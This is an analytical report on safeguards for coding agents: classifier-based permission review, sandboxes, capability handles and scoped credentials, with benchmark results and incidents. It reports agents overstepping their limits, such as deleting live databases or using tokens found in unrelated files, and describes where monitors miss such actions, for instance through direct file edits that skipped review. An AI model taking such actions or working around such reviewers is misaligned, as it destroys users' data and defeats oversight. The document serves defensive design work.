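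The classifier's instructions are to judge what a command would do, however the command is worded. If the agent wrote a script earlier in the session and now runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script. It checks the action against more than twenty block rules, including ones for irreversible deletion, searching for usable credentials, and changing jobs the agent didn't create. It then considers a few exceptions, such as installing packages the project already lists, and finally whether the user authorized the action.

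Under the strict rules for reading consent, anything the agent chose to do on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and a question like "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction. If the user asks the agent to clean up old branches, the classifier should block a mass deletion on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

After a block, the harness gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach without working around the refusal, so a mistaken block usually requires only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness prompts the user, or ends the process if the agent is running unattended.

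### What the classifier doesn't receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages, which might contain a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It also removes the tools' output, which might contain planted instructions.

Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tools' output made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly asked for, because nothing in its input showed that they had authorized them.

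Of the six facts an authorization decision needs, this design supplies the grant and the agent's past actions fairly well. It also gives some indication of where a credential came from, because searching for a token is a tool call. But the classifier has to infer the target and the effect mostly from the commands, and it often has no information about whether anyone could undo the damage. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, noting that if the user never mentioned "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or invented it.

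### Nine misses in 52

In March 2026, Anthropic reported how the classifier performed on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees' agents and on 52 real overeager actions. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions during the session, or someone had flagged it afterwards.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

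The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets more overeager actions through. The 17% is nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30% from sampling error alone. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

Even if the classifier needlessly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, most of its blocks can be mistakes, because nearly all actions are harmless. Suppose one action in 1,000 is overeager. Out of 100,000 actions, the classifier would correctly block 83 of the 100 overeager ones and needlessly block about 400 harmless ones, so five of every six blocks would be mistakes. That is tolerable if each mistake leads to just one retry, but it makes the number of blocks a poor measure of the harm prevented. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block, and presents this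 as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a 0.4% error rate would produce the same figure if every session consisted of 26 harmless actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, if a user said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the classifier could treat that as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. It could also treat approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The strict consent rules are themselves written instructions to a model, and the model doesn't always follow them.

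*Ajar* (2026), a study of defenses for agents, shows how much weight auto mode gives to the user's words. To test its verdicts, the researchers put an instruction to make a particular call in the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. Allowing the call is often correct, since a user who asks for a specific action has normally authorized it. But a user who asks for `npm run db:reset` may not know that the settings file points to a live database.

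### 128 ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests whose purpose was clear but whose scope was not. The requests were to delete git branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart services or delete stored files. The researchers worded each request in 32 ways, varying how explicit it was, how many things it might cover and how much was at stake. Every test environment contained both items the agent was allowed to change and similarly named ones it had to leave alone.

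The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 changes, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of those.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits in tier 2 | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

The file edits never reached the classifier. The test environments kept their records of jobs and stored files in data files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command-line tool, it edited those records directly. Ji and colleagues emphasize that the agent was using the tool it had available, not trying to evade review.

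This part of the result depends on the artificial setup. On a real cluster, removing a line from a local file wouldn't normally cancel anyone's job. The risk is more realistic for teams whose project files define their live servers, although an edit to those files often has no effect until someone applies it.

The 70.3% is harder to discount. Ji and colleagues found that the classifier rarely flagged a command to delete a colleague's branch, but gave more scrutiny to a command that deleted several branches at once. They suggest that it judges the size of an operation instead of checking whether the user authorized that target. To check, the classifier would need information such as the list of branches and their owners, but auto mode withholds all tool output from it.

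The figures only modestly support this explanation. Auto mode missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it used a broad description. The paper says the confidence intervals for these two rates don't overlap, but the intervals it gives do (83.3 to 100% and 65.6 to 88.9%). The difference is also weaker within each type of job.

The classifier was stricter when the stakes were higher, but not much more accurate. For production systems and other high-impact targets, auto mode missed 74.7% of unsafe actions instead of 88.1%, but it blocked 34.8% of safe ones instead of 9.2%. Overall, the agent finished 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, a difference of about four tasks.

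These results differ from Anthropic's mainly because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic collected overeager actions from everyday work, some of them probably blatant. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rates directly with the 17%. They also tested one model on invented tasks and used another model to label the actions, although a person agreed with 44 of the 50 labels checked. Teams whose agents mostly write code can probably expect results closer to Anthropic's, but the higher figure is more of a concern for teams that ask agents to tidy up shared infrastructure.

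### Damage inside a trusted tool

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a different blind spot. In 102 tasks, the user asked the agent to run one of the project's own tools, which also deleted or overwrote an important file. Each task was paired with a safe one that used the same request and command but a harmless version of the tool.

With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. In one, the user asked for `make migrate`. Auto mode allowed the command, which made the requested database change but also dropped three tables. Wu and colleagues used models from companies other than Anthropic as the agent and the classifier, so the result is better evidence about auto mode's design than about Anthropic's classifier.

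They also built a reviewer and varied how much information it received. With the full conversation but no evidence of what the command would do, it reduced harm to 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, but it blocked the command in 61.8% of the safe twins. With a report of the changes the command had actually made in an isolated container, harm fell to 7.8% and the reviewer blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins. A more suspicious reviewer can therefore prevent accidents, but without such a report it also blocks many safe commands.

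### What changed after March

Anthropic has since begun to supply some of the missing facts. For example, auto mode checks git status and where a push will send code. These checks give the classifier specific facts about the project without requiring it to read the agent's justifications or tool output. Similar checks for databases and rented disks would need other sources of information.

Anthropic has also added "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier should block even if the user requests them, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Organizations can add their own. Unlike an ordinary deny rule, a hard deny works only if the classifier recognizes that the action belongs in the category.

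Some evidence suggests that the extra context helps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and rules for handling data. On one of two sets of attacks, which Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These were deliberate attacks, so the improvement may not be the same for accidents.

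The comparison of flagged sessions comes closer to measuring accidents in real use. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

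This doesn't show that auto mode reduced harm by the same proportion across all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. The same percentages would mean about six harmful sessions with manual approval and seven in auto mode. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number of sessions flagged in each mode. People may also choose manual approval for riskier work. The result fits with auto mode being safer and with the classifier doing much better than human testers on planted commands, but a randomized comparison would be far more convincing.

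### The same operation under different permissions

A good reviewer must also allow an action when the user has authorized it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with *AuthorizationPairs*, a benchmark released in October 2026. Each of its 50 scenarios places one operation in four contexts. The operation is permitted in two and forbidden in the other two. For example, a refund is permitted while an employee has delegated authority to issue it and forbidden after someone revokes that authority. A reviewer that always allows or always refuses gets half the cases right.

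They tested eight reviewers on 160 cases from 40 of the scenarios. Two made no errors: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, a general model, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, a model designed to apply written policies. Others did badly. Qwen3Guard, which screens text for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. Most of those operations were wrong because permission was missing, so they would have looked innocuous to a content filter.

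The perfect scores show that a model can interpret permissions accurately when given all the relevant evidence. But the test included only 80 forbidden cases, so the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as about 4%.

A harder test used 1,215 requests from public examples of two systems for writing access policies, OpenFGA and Cedar. Those systems provided the correct answers.

| Reviewer | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Permitted requests approved (of 767) |
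|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, then Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time. Its one wrong approval let a user view a folder because the user owned a document inside it. Adding Safeguard as a second reviewer corrected that error but also refused 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved. If these requests were typical, the second reviewer would be worth adding only if a wrong approval was more than 171 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The tradeoff can be much better when the first reviewer is weak. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B made 261 wrong approvals on its own, and adding Qwen3.5-27B as a second reviewer corrected 260 of them while refusing only eight permitted requests that Qwen3.5-9B had approved.

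The policy systems had already answered all 1,215 requests correctly with ordinary code. If a team can express a permission as a formal rule, it has little reason to use a model to interpret it. A model is more useful for permissions that the user expressed only in conversation.

Jing and colleagues also found that a broken reviewer can look safe if only the harm it prevents is measured. In one test, Qwen3.5-9B had to explain its reasoning in a set format. It allowed none of the 80 forbidden operations, but 58 of those blocks happened because its answer was unusable, and it approved only ten of the 80 permitted operations. When the software forced its answers into the correct format, it still allowed no forbidden operations and approved 71 permitted ones.

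### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex also has a reviewing model but relies much more on the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the model reviews only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, mainly requests to go beyond the sandbox. Anything the sandbox already permits runs without review.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the process with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user.

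| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Read-only tools and edits inside the project | Everything the sandbox permits |
| Reviewer receives | User messages, tool calls and selected facts such as git status | User messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and tool output |
| Limit on refusals | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews within one turn |
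| Overeager actions caught | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases |

The two detection rates come from different tests, so they don't show which reviewer is better. OpenAI's reviewer receives more information and can make its own read-only checks, although it rarely does. It could in principle discover that a branch belonged to a colleague. But tool output can contain misleading text, which is why Anthropic withholds it from its reviewer.

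OpenAI reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This shows that it seldom interrupts people's work, but its agreement with users who approve nearly everything is weak evidence of good judgement.

If the reviewer refuses something the user wants, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which considers the approval but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. This approval is much narrower than Claude Code's "Yes, and don't ask again".

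Auto-review's main weakness in preventing accidents is that it doesn't examine actions inside the sandbox. If the only copy of a nine-hour simulation's results were in the project's `build` folder, Codex could delete it without review, because agents can normally write there. Auto mode would at least send the shell command to its classifier, though the classifier might lack evidence that the folder held anything valuable.

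### What a fallible reviewer can guarantee

A probabilistic reviewer can reduce the expected number of accidents, but it can't guarantee that any particular action is safe. Trębacz and colleagues say they don't expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees, and they found ways to mislead the reviewer in their own tests.

In the database reset example, ten commands a year would wipe live databases. If a reviewer missed 17% of them, the company would lose 1.7 databases a year on average and have about a 16% chance of losing none that year. At a 7% miss rate, that chance would rise to 48%. The reviewer is much better than letting all ten commands run, but a simple lookup does better when the missing fact is easy to obtain. With a lookup in a list of live databases, the company would lose about one database every ten years.

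A reviewer's miss rate also depends on the work, as the gap between the two main tests of auto mode shows, and it can vary between identical runs. Jing and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B the same cases and prompt three times, with settings that allow some randomness. It approved three of the 80 forbidden operations in one run, none in another and 14 in the last.

Retries add to the risk. If an agent tried three versions of a forbidden action, and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would get through 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a reviewer that blocks one version is likely to block the next, and the agent is instructed not to retry. The limit of three refusals in a row matters because ordinary code enforces it, regardless of either model's output.

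A reviewer like auto mode's would probably have helped in two of the four well-documented accidents. Replit's user had announced the freeze, so the reviewer would have had the decisive fact. At PocketOS, the agent used a token it had found, which resembles the credential searches that auto mode's rules prohibit. It is less clear whether the reviewer would have helped in the Prisma accident, because the user had allowed changes to the database's structure and the reviewer might not have known that the "shadow" address led to the live system. In the directory-link accident, the user had asked for a fresh mirror, and the reviewer could have read the agent's script but wouldn't have seen where the 614 links led.

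When a reviewer misses a harmful command, nothing about the review limits the damage, because the agent still has all the access it had before. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison agreed that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every step, but he preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

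## Would giving an agent separate capabilities prevent the damage?

Separate capabilities would confine an agent's mistakes to the files and services it needs for a task, but the agent could still ruin those. A capability here is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries the right to use it in stated ways. For example, a script that holds only a handle for listing and deleting the contents of one folder can't delete anything elsewhere, even if the reviewing model and the user both misjudge the command.

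Two agent designs from 2026, PORTICO and Agent libOS, give agents separate capabilities. Both enforced their rules in their own tests, but those tests didn't measure how many real accidents the designs would prevent.

### One object for the name and the permission

The idea dates from the mid-1960s, when researchers at MIT were working out how to let many people safely share one computer. Each computation would have a list of capabilities and could use only the objects on that list. An entry might let a program read a block of memory but not write to it. The lists were partly meant to limit accidents. Someone testing a new program expects it to have faults, so the testing tools would run it with a shorter list of its own, which kept it from accidentally destroying the tester's other data. A clean-up script that an agent has just written is also a new program that may have faults.

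Most operating systems instead attach an access list to each file, showing which user accounts may do what with it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, argue that such systems in practice treat all of a user's programs alike, whereas a capability system can give each running program its own rights. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* points out that even the card game Solitaire runs with all its user's privileges. An access list does little to limit the harm a program can do, though it helps establish afterwards whose account was responsible.

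Access lists also separate the name of a file from the permission to use it. When a program names a file, the operating system checks whether any permission the program holds covers that file, even one the program received for an unrelated purpose.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" of this going wrong at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was in a system folder called SYSX and kept statistics there about which language features people used, so Tymshare gave it permission to write in that folder.

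Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in SYSX too. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare but no way to specify whose authority it was using. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

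Hardy considers the obvious fixes, which fail for the same reasons as a denylist. If the compiler refused every file in another folder, customers would lose a useful feature. If it refused every file in SYSX, it would block people with legitimate access to that folder. If it refused only the billing file, the other sensitive files would remain exposed, and someone would have to update the compiler for each new one. Tymshare's rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". The company then let programs choose which of their two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two.

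With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for it to pass, so the compiler wouldn't need to check file names.

A coding agent can also be a confused deputy. Suppose a company runs an agent under an account that can write to every team's storage. A developer who is allowed to change only the website asks the agent to delete the old exports in `/shared/exports`. The developer thinks they are left over from the website, but they belong to the finance team. The deletion succeeds because the agent's account has permission to delete the files, even though the developer's does not. If the request had to include a capability to the folder, the deletion would have failed because the developer had none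 to give.

On a laptop, the agent and the developer usually share one account, so the agent can misuse only one person's authority. But that authority covers many jobs. The PocketOS agent was working on a test environment when it used a token that could also delete the live database.

### Narrowing, passing on and taking back

A capability can be written as a pair (r, A), where r is a resource and A is the set of actions it permits. The holder can make a weaker one, (r′, A′), if r′ is part of r and A′ contains only actions in A. Security researchers call this attenuation. A harness that holds a capability for the project folder with the actions {list, read, write, delete} could give a clean-up script a capability for the `build` folder with {list, delete}. The script could then pass on only those rights or fewer.

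Miller and Shapiro say in *Paradigm Regained* that an access-control system should make it easy to share the rights people need to cooperate, while limiting the spread of rights that would create vulnerabilities. Capabilities do this by restricting who can pass what to whom. In the scheme Miller and colleagues describe, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if Alice already has access to both of them. A group of programs with no route to the production database therefore can't acquire one by passing capabilities among themselves.

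A capability can be revoked if it goes through a forwarder, a small go-between that relays requests to the resource. Miller and colleagues give this answer to critics, who often claimed that capabilities could not be taken back. The harness would give the script a reference to the forwarder instead of the folder, and keep a separate control that switches the forwarder off. Once the harness uses that control, the script still has its reference but can no longer use it to reach the folder. Any program the script has passed the reference to loses access at the same moment.

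### The same clean-up with and without a handle

Suppose the agent has to clear out the `build` folder from the earlier example. The folder holds 400 compiled files and a link called `assets`, which leads to the design team's 3,000 images. The developer's account can change those images. The agent writes a script that deletes everything it finds and follows links as it goes.

In the first run, the script has all of the developer's rights. In the second, the harness opens `build` and passes the script a handle that lets it list and delete the folder's contents but not follow links out of the folder.

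| Step | With the developer's rights | With the handle |
|---|---|---|
| List `build` | Finds 400 files and the link | Finds 400 files and the link |
| Delete the 400 files | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Open the folder that `assets` leads to | Succeeds | Fails, because it is outside `build` |
| Delete the 3,000 images | Succeeds | Impossible |
| Delete the link itself | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The script is the same both times. The handle protects the images even though the developer and the agent may not have known about the link, and the harness may not have detected it. A reviewing model would have needed information about the link to decide correctly. A similar handle to the old mirror would also have protected the 48,218 live files in the September accident.

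The harness must pass an open reference to the folder rather than the path `build`. If the system looked up the path repeatedly, another program could replace the folder with a link between lookups, and the script would act on the folder the link points to.

### Capsicum, SHILL and Landlock

Operating systems already have mechanisms for this. Capsicum, presented in 2010, adds capabilities to the operating system FreeBSD. A program first opens the files and folders it needs, which gives it a handle to each, then enters a "capability mode" that it can't leave. From then on it can use only the handles it holds, each with its own list of permitted actions. It can open a file inside a folder it has a handle to, but Capsicum blocks any path or link that leads out of that folder. Programs usually need some rewriting to run in this mode. An ordinary `rm` would fail because it looks up files by their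 usual paths instead of through a folder handle.

SHILL, from 2014, applies the same idea to shell scripts. A SHILL script receives capabilities as arguments and can't reach a file just by naming it. A contract at the top lists what the script may do with each capability. For the clean-up, the contract would require one folder, with permission to list and delete. A contract can also let a script create a new subfolder and do anything inside it while only reading the rest. When the script starts an ordinary program, SHILL runs that program in a sandbox with only the capabilities the script passes to it. This makes SHILL a close match for coding agents, which mostly write short scripts that call other people's programs. But agents write ordinary shell commands far more often than SHILL contracts, so a harness would have to translate those commands into SHILL.

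Landlock, part of Linux since 2021, lets a process give up rights for itself and every process it starts, with separate rules for reading, writing and deleting in different folders. Programs still refer to files by path, so Landlock isn't a capability system in Hardy's sense, but existing programs can run under it without changes. In the clean-up, Landlock would block the deletion of the images because it checks where a file really is, not the path the script used. A process can't get back the rights it has given up, so a harness would start a new process for each command to vary them.

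None of the three runs natively on Windows, where the September accident happened.

### PORTICO withdraws access when a subtask ends

A capability that an agent needs early in a task may become a risk later if the agent still holds it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a program between the agent and its tools that grants access for one subtask and then withdraws it. Somebody first writes a contract for the task. It lists the resources the agent starts with, the extra ones it may request, the events that end each grant, and anything forbidden throughout.

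In the paper's main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`:

1. The agent starts with the first file, its test and the command that runs the test.
2. It tries to read some notes on packaging. PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids it.
3. It requests the second file. The contract lists this as a permitted extension, so PORTICO issues handles for reading and editing it.
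4. The agent makes the change, and the tests pass.
5. PORTICO withdraws the handles. If the agent tries to use one again, the call fails.

PORTICO ends a grant only after a trusted event, such as the result of a test that PORTICO launched. If the agent says it has finished the subtask or needs the file again, that has no effect.

Santos-Grueiro tested the system mainly with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small open model, and ran each task five times. The first group of tasks, 17 in all, made forbidden resources easy to reach. The second group had 37 coding tasks, many of which needed a file outside the starting set.

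| Set-up | First set: runs with a forbidden effect | Second set: tasks completed | Second set: runs that stayed in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Fixed allowlist | 82% | 97% | 92% |
| Coarse sandbox | 86% | 97% | 91% |
| PORTICO, starting resources only | 0% | 21% | 100% |
| PORTICO with extra grants | 0% | 87% | 100% |

The same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what the scorer counted as a violation. The counts of zero violations therefore show that the program enforces its contract, but not that a developer's contract would forbid the right things.

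With only its starting resources, the agent failed at about four in five tasks, so least privilege is nearly useless if the initial grant can't be expanded. Letting the agent request more resources recovered most of the loss. In a smaller set of harmless tasks that needed extra files, it requested one grant per task on average. A person approving each grant would see about one prompt per task, far fewer than the hundreds a session can produce now.

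To isolate the effect of withdrawing access, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants but never ended them. In ten runs, the agent tried to reread a file after its grant had ended. PORTICO blocked it every time, and the other version always allowed it. In six more cases, the model was told to reuse an old handle to change a file, alter git's data or contact a server. PORTICO stopped all six, and the other version stopped none. These results confirm that the mechanism works, but because the tests prompted the reuse, they don't measure how often an agent would misuse an old permission on its own.

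Withdrawing access can also prevent agents from finishing tasks. On real Python projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while the version that never withdrew access completed all 42. Some contracts ended a grant too early, and some agents failed to request a new one. In the main comparison on real projects, every set-up, including full access, completed all 14 tasks without a forbidden effect, so the comparison could not show PORTICO improving safety on ordinary work.

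### Agent libOS puts a ceiling on the whole task

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) deals with agents that change as they work by loading new instructions, writing their own tools or starting other agents. The software layer it describes handles an agent's access to files, git, the shell and remote services. Its main principle is that a new tool changes what an agent can request but not what it has permission to do.

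Each capability specifies a resource, the permitted actions, who issued it and who holds it. It can also expire or work only a set number of times. The organization running the agent can add a limit on the whole task, and an action must fall within both the capability and that limit. A user's approval can't make up for a missing capability. If the agent starts a second agent, it can pass on its own rights or narrower ones. Restoring a saved session doesn't bring back rights revoked after the session was saved.

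Git is a good test of the design because its command line has many options, some of which can run other programs. Agent libOS gives the agent a fixed set of operations on one repository, such as creating a branch or comparing two versions, instead of letting it write git commands. Operations it classes as destructive need extra rights and a person's approval. That approval creates a capability that covers only that exact operation and works once.

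Before any change, the agent must also supply a token from an earlier read of the repository. The token summarizes the state of the branches, files and settings. Agent libOS checks the token again just before the operation and refuses the operation if anything has changed. This ensures that the operation runs in the same state in which somebody judged it. For example, if a developer saved new edits after approving a reset, the reset should fail instead of erasing them.

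Zhang ran 33 scripted tasks through the full system and three simpler arrangements.

| Arrangement | Tasks that passed the safety check | Unauthorized share of the effects |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to tools | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |
| Confirmation before tool calls | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 |
| Blocking whole categories of tool | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |
| Agent libOS | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 |

Agent libOS also blocked none of the permitted actions. But the plans were fixed in advance, so no model made any decisions, and Zhang describes the three alternatives as deliberately simple. The one labelled a sandbox was only a rule about categories of tool. Removing single parts of the system made little difference. Without the rule that narrows a second agent's rights, for instance, one effect in 120 was unauthorized.

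A real model then safely completed 12 longer jobs, including repository maintenance and a refund in a web portal. Twelve successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, and no other system attempted the same jobs for comparison.

### Harm inside the grant, and programs that need everything

If `build` in the clean-up example also contained the only copy of a nine-hour simulation's results, the script would delete them, since the handle permits deletion there. A capability records which actions its holder may take on a resource, but not which files the developer needs to keep.

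Harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of the incidents and exploits that Zhong and colleagues studied, so giving the agent a capability for only that folder could have prevented at most that share. Narrower capabilities would prevent more, but not all of the damage, because an agent that can edit a source file can also overwrite it with an empty one.

Ordinary development tools make narrow handles difficult to use. A test suite may need the project, the language's libraries, a temporary folder, a local database and a browser. SHILL lets scripts bundle the capabilities a program needs into packages called wallets, which saves work, but the program still needs the same access. If the harness grants all this access every time, the agent has most of the ambient authority it started with, but leaving something out makes the tests fail for reasons unrelated to the code.

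The new designs also depend on the agent being unable to bypass them. PORTICO tries to work out which files and services a shell command will use, and refuses the command or asks for approval if it can't. Santos-Grueiro limits the guarantees to calls that pass through PORTICO. Agent libOS tightly restricts git, but Zhang notes that an interpreter with separate permission to run could call git with the user's full authority. Agent libOS's git tools also can't clone a repository or change its remote addresses. A developer who needs those operations may well give the agent a shell, and would then need an operating-system sandbox underneath.

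### Who chooses the grants?

PORTICO's tests used contracts prepared before the agent started. The agent could no longer do the task after Santos-Grueiro removed a permitted extension from one contract, and when the contract wrongly listed the packaging notes as an extension, PORTICO let the agent read them. Eight templates covered the 70 tasks in one audit, which suggests that a team wouldn't have to write every contract from scratch. But Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one.

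A developer who types "the tests are failing, probably stale build files" won't write a contract. A model could draft one, as in Conseca and Progent, but it might misread the request. For small jobs, it would be simpler to have the developer select `build` in a file dialog. This would both identify the folder and grant access to it, much as a Tymshare customer would have passed the compiler a capability to the output file. The harness wouldn't have to interpret the request to find the target, but it would still have to work out which actions to allow. A developer who had forgotten about the simulation results would also select the folder anyway.

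### No common test

A team choosing between a sandbox and a capability system has little evidence to guide it. Rashidi's survey includes five papers on isolation and six on access control and capabilities, including PORTICO. None of the eleven compares a design from one group with a design from the other on a shared benchmark, so the survey can't show which approach prevents more harm, or whether using both is better than using either alone.

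PORTICO's comparison with a "coarse sandbox" only partly fills this gap, because Santos-Grueiro configured that sandbox for the study and also wrote the tasks and contracts. A fairer test would use a sandbox people already rely on, such as the one in Codex, and tasks written by someone else.

Rashidi proposes replaying the overeager actions recorded in OverEager-Bench against a system such as PORTICO to count how many it would have stopped. The result would depend heavily on how narrow the grants were. In the benchmark's tidy-up scenario, a handle that permitted deletion anywhere in the folder would have let the agent delete the production credentials along with the two rubbish files. Separate handles for the rubbish files would have protected the credentials, but somebody would first have had to identify those files, which was the job the user had given the agent.

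## What would narrower credentials have prevented?

Narrower credentials would have stopped the PocketOS deletion, and probably the losses at Replit and in the Prisma accident, because in all three cases the agent needed a login or token to reach the live data. They would not have saved the 48,218 files that an agent deleted from a developer's own disk.

Credentials matter most for remote services, which a folder handle or a sandbox on the developer's machine can't protect. A hosting company can use only the request and the token that came with it to decide what to allow.

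### What a token proves

When a program attaches a token to a request, the service uses the token to determine which account the request belongs to and what that account has allowed. Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. *Back to the Future*, a post on agent credentials by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that bearer tokens and fixed API keys don't prove the identity of whoever presents them.

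A valid token therefore shows only that somebody once attached certain rights to this string, not who is using it now or for what. The service receives the command c and the credential k and can look up much of the state s, but all it knows about the grant g is the rights in the token. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's API has always worked this way, with a client authenticating and naming an operation, which the API then runs.

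Some newer schemes tie a token to a cryptographic key, so that a stolen copy is useless without the key. NIST recommends one of these schemes to protect against theft, but it would do less to prevent accidents, because an agent running as the user can often read both the key and the token.

### The PocketOS token

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. The agent found it in a file unrelated to its task. The token allowed any operation on anything in the account, including deleting volumes.

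Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that the right scope existed, but admitted that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and made it easiest to create one that was too broad.

Each is partly right. Railway's *Public API* documentation lists a project token that works in only one environment of one project, and in an older support thread a customer named pascal was already trying to use one. But the documentation lists no token limited to particular operations, such as changing domains.

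The question is which single restriction would have made the deletion fail.

| Restriction on the domain token | Would the deletion have failed? |
|---|---|
| Operation: add and remove domains only | Yes, whichever volume the agent named |
| Resource: domain records only | Yes, because a volume isn't a domain record |
| Resource: one project only | No, if the project contained the live volume |
| Environment: staging only | Probably, unless both environments shared the volume |
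| Environment: production only | No |

Limiting which operations the token could perform was the surest protection, but Railway didn't offer that. A token limited to one environment could probably still have deleted the live volume. The agent was working in staging when it destroyed production data, but the token it found was for managing domains. Because PocketOS's customers used the production system, that token would probably have been limited to production.

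An expiry time might have worked too. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) describes the token as long-lived. If it had expired an hour after Crane finished with the domains, it would have been invalid by the time the agent found it.

Some mistakes would get past all of these limits. The customer in *Postgress volume lost* had two volumes attached to a database at the same location, which stopped the database from starting. The customer tried to delete the spare volume but deleted the production data instead. The job required permission to delete a production volume, so a token limited to that job would still have allowed the mistake.

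### Credentials for one staging task

Suppose a team asks an agent to find out why the staging copy of a booking site can't log in to its database. The agent has to read logs, correct a setting, redeploy the site and make a test booking. The following rights would be enough, and they could all expire after an hour.

| Resource | Rights for this task |
|---|---|
| Staging site | Read logs, read and change settings, deploy |
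| Staging database | Read, add and change rows |
| Production database | None, or read-only if the agent must compare the two |
| Domains and volumes | None |
| Backups | None |

Few services can express all of this in one token, so a team would have to combine several mechanisms.

The simplest safeguard is to keep test and production in separate accounts. If no credential on the laptop opens the production account, the agent can't damage production with any credential it finds on the laptop. The two accounts need separate logins because a Railway account token covers every workspace its owner belongs to. Moving production to a second workspace under the same login wouldn't have protected PocketOS.

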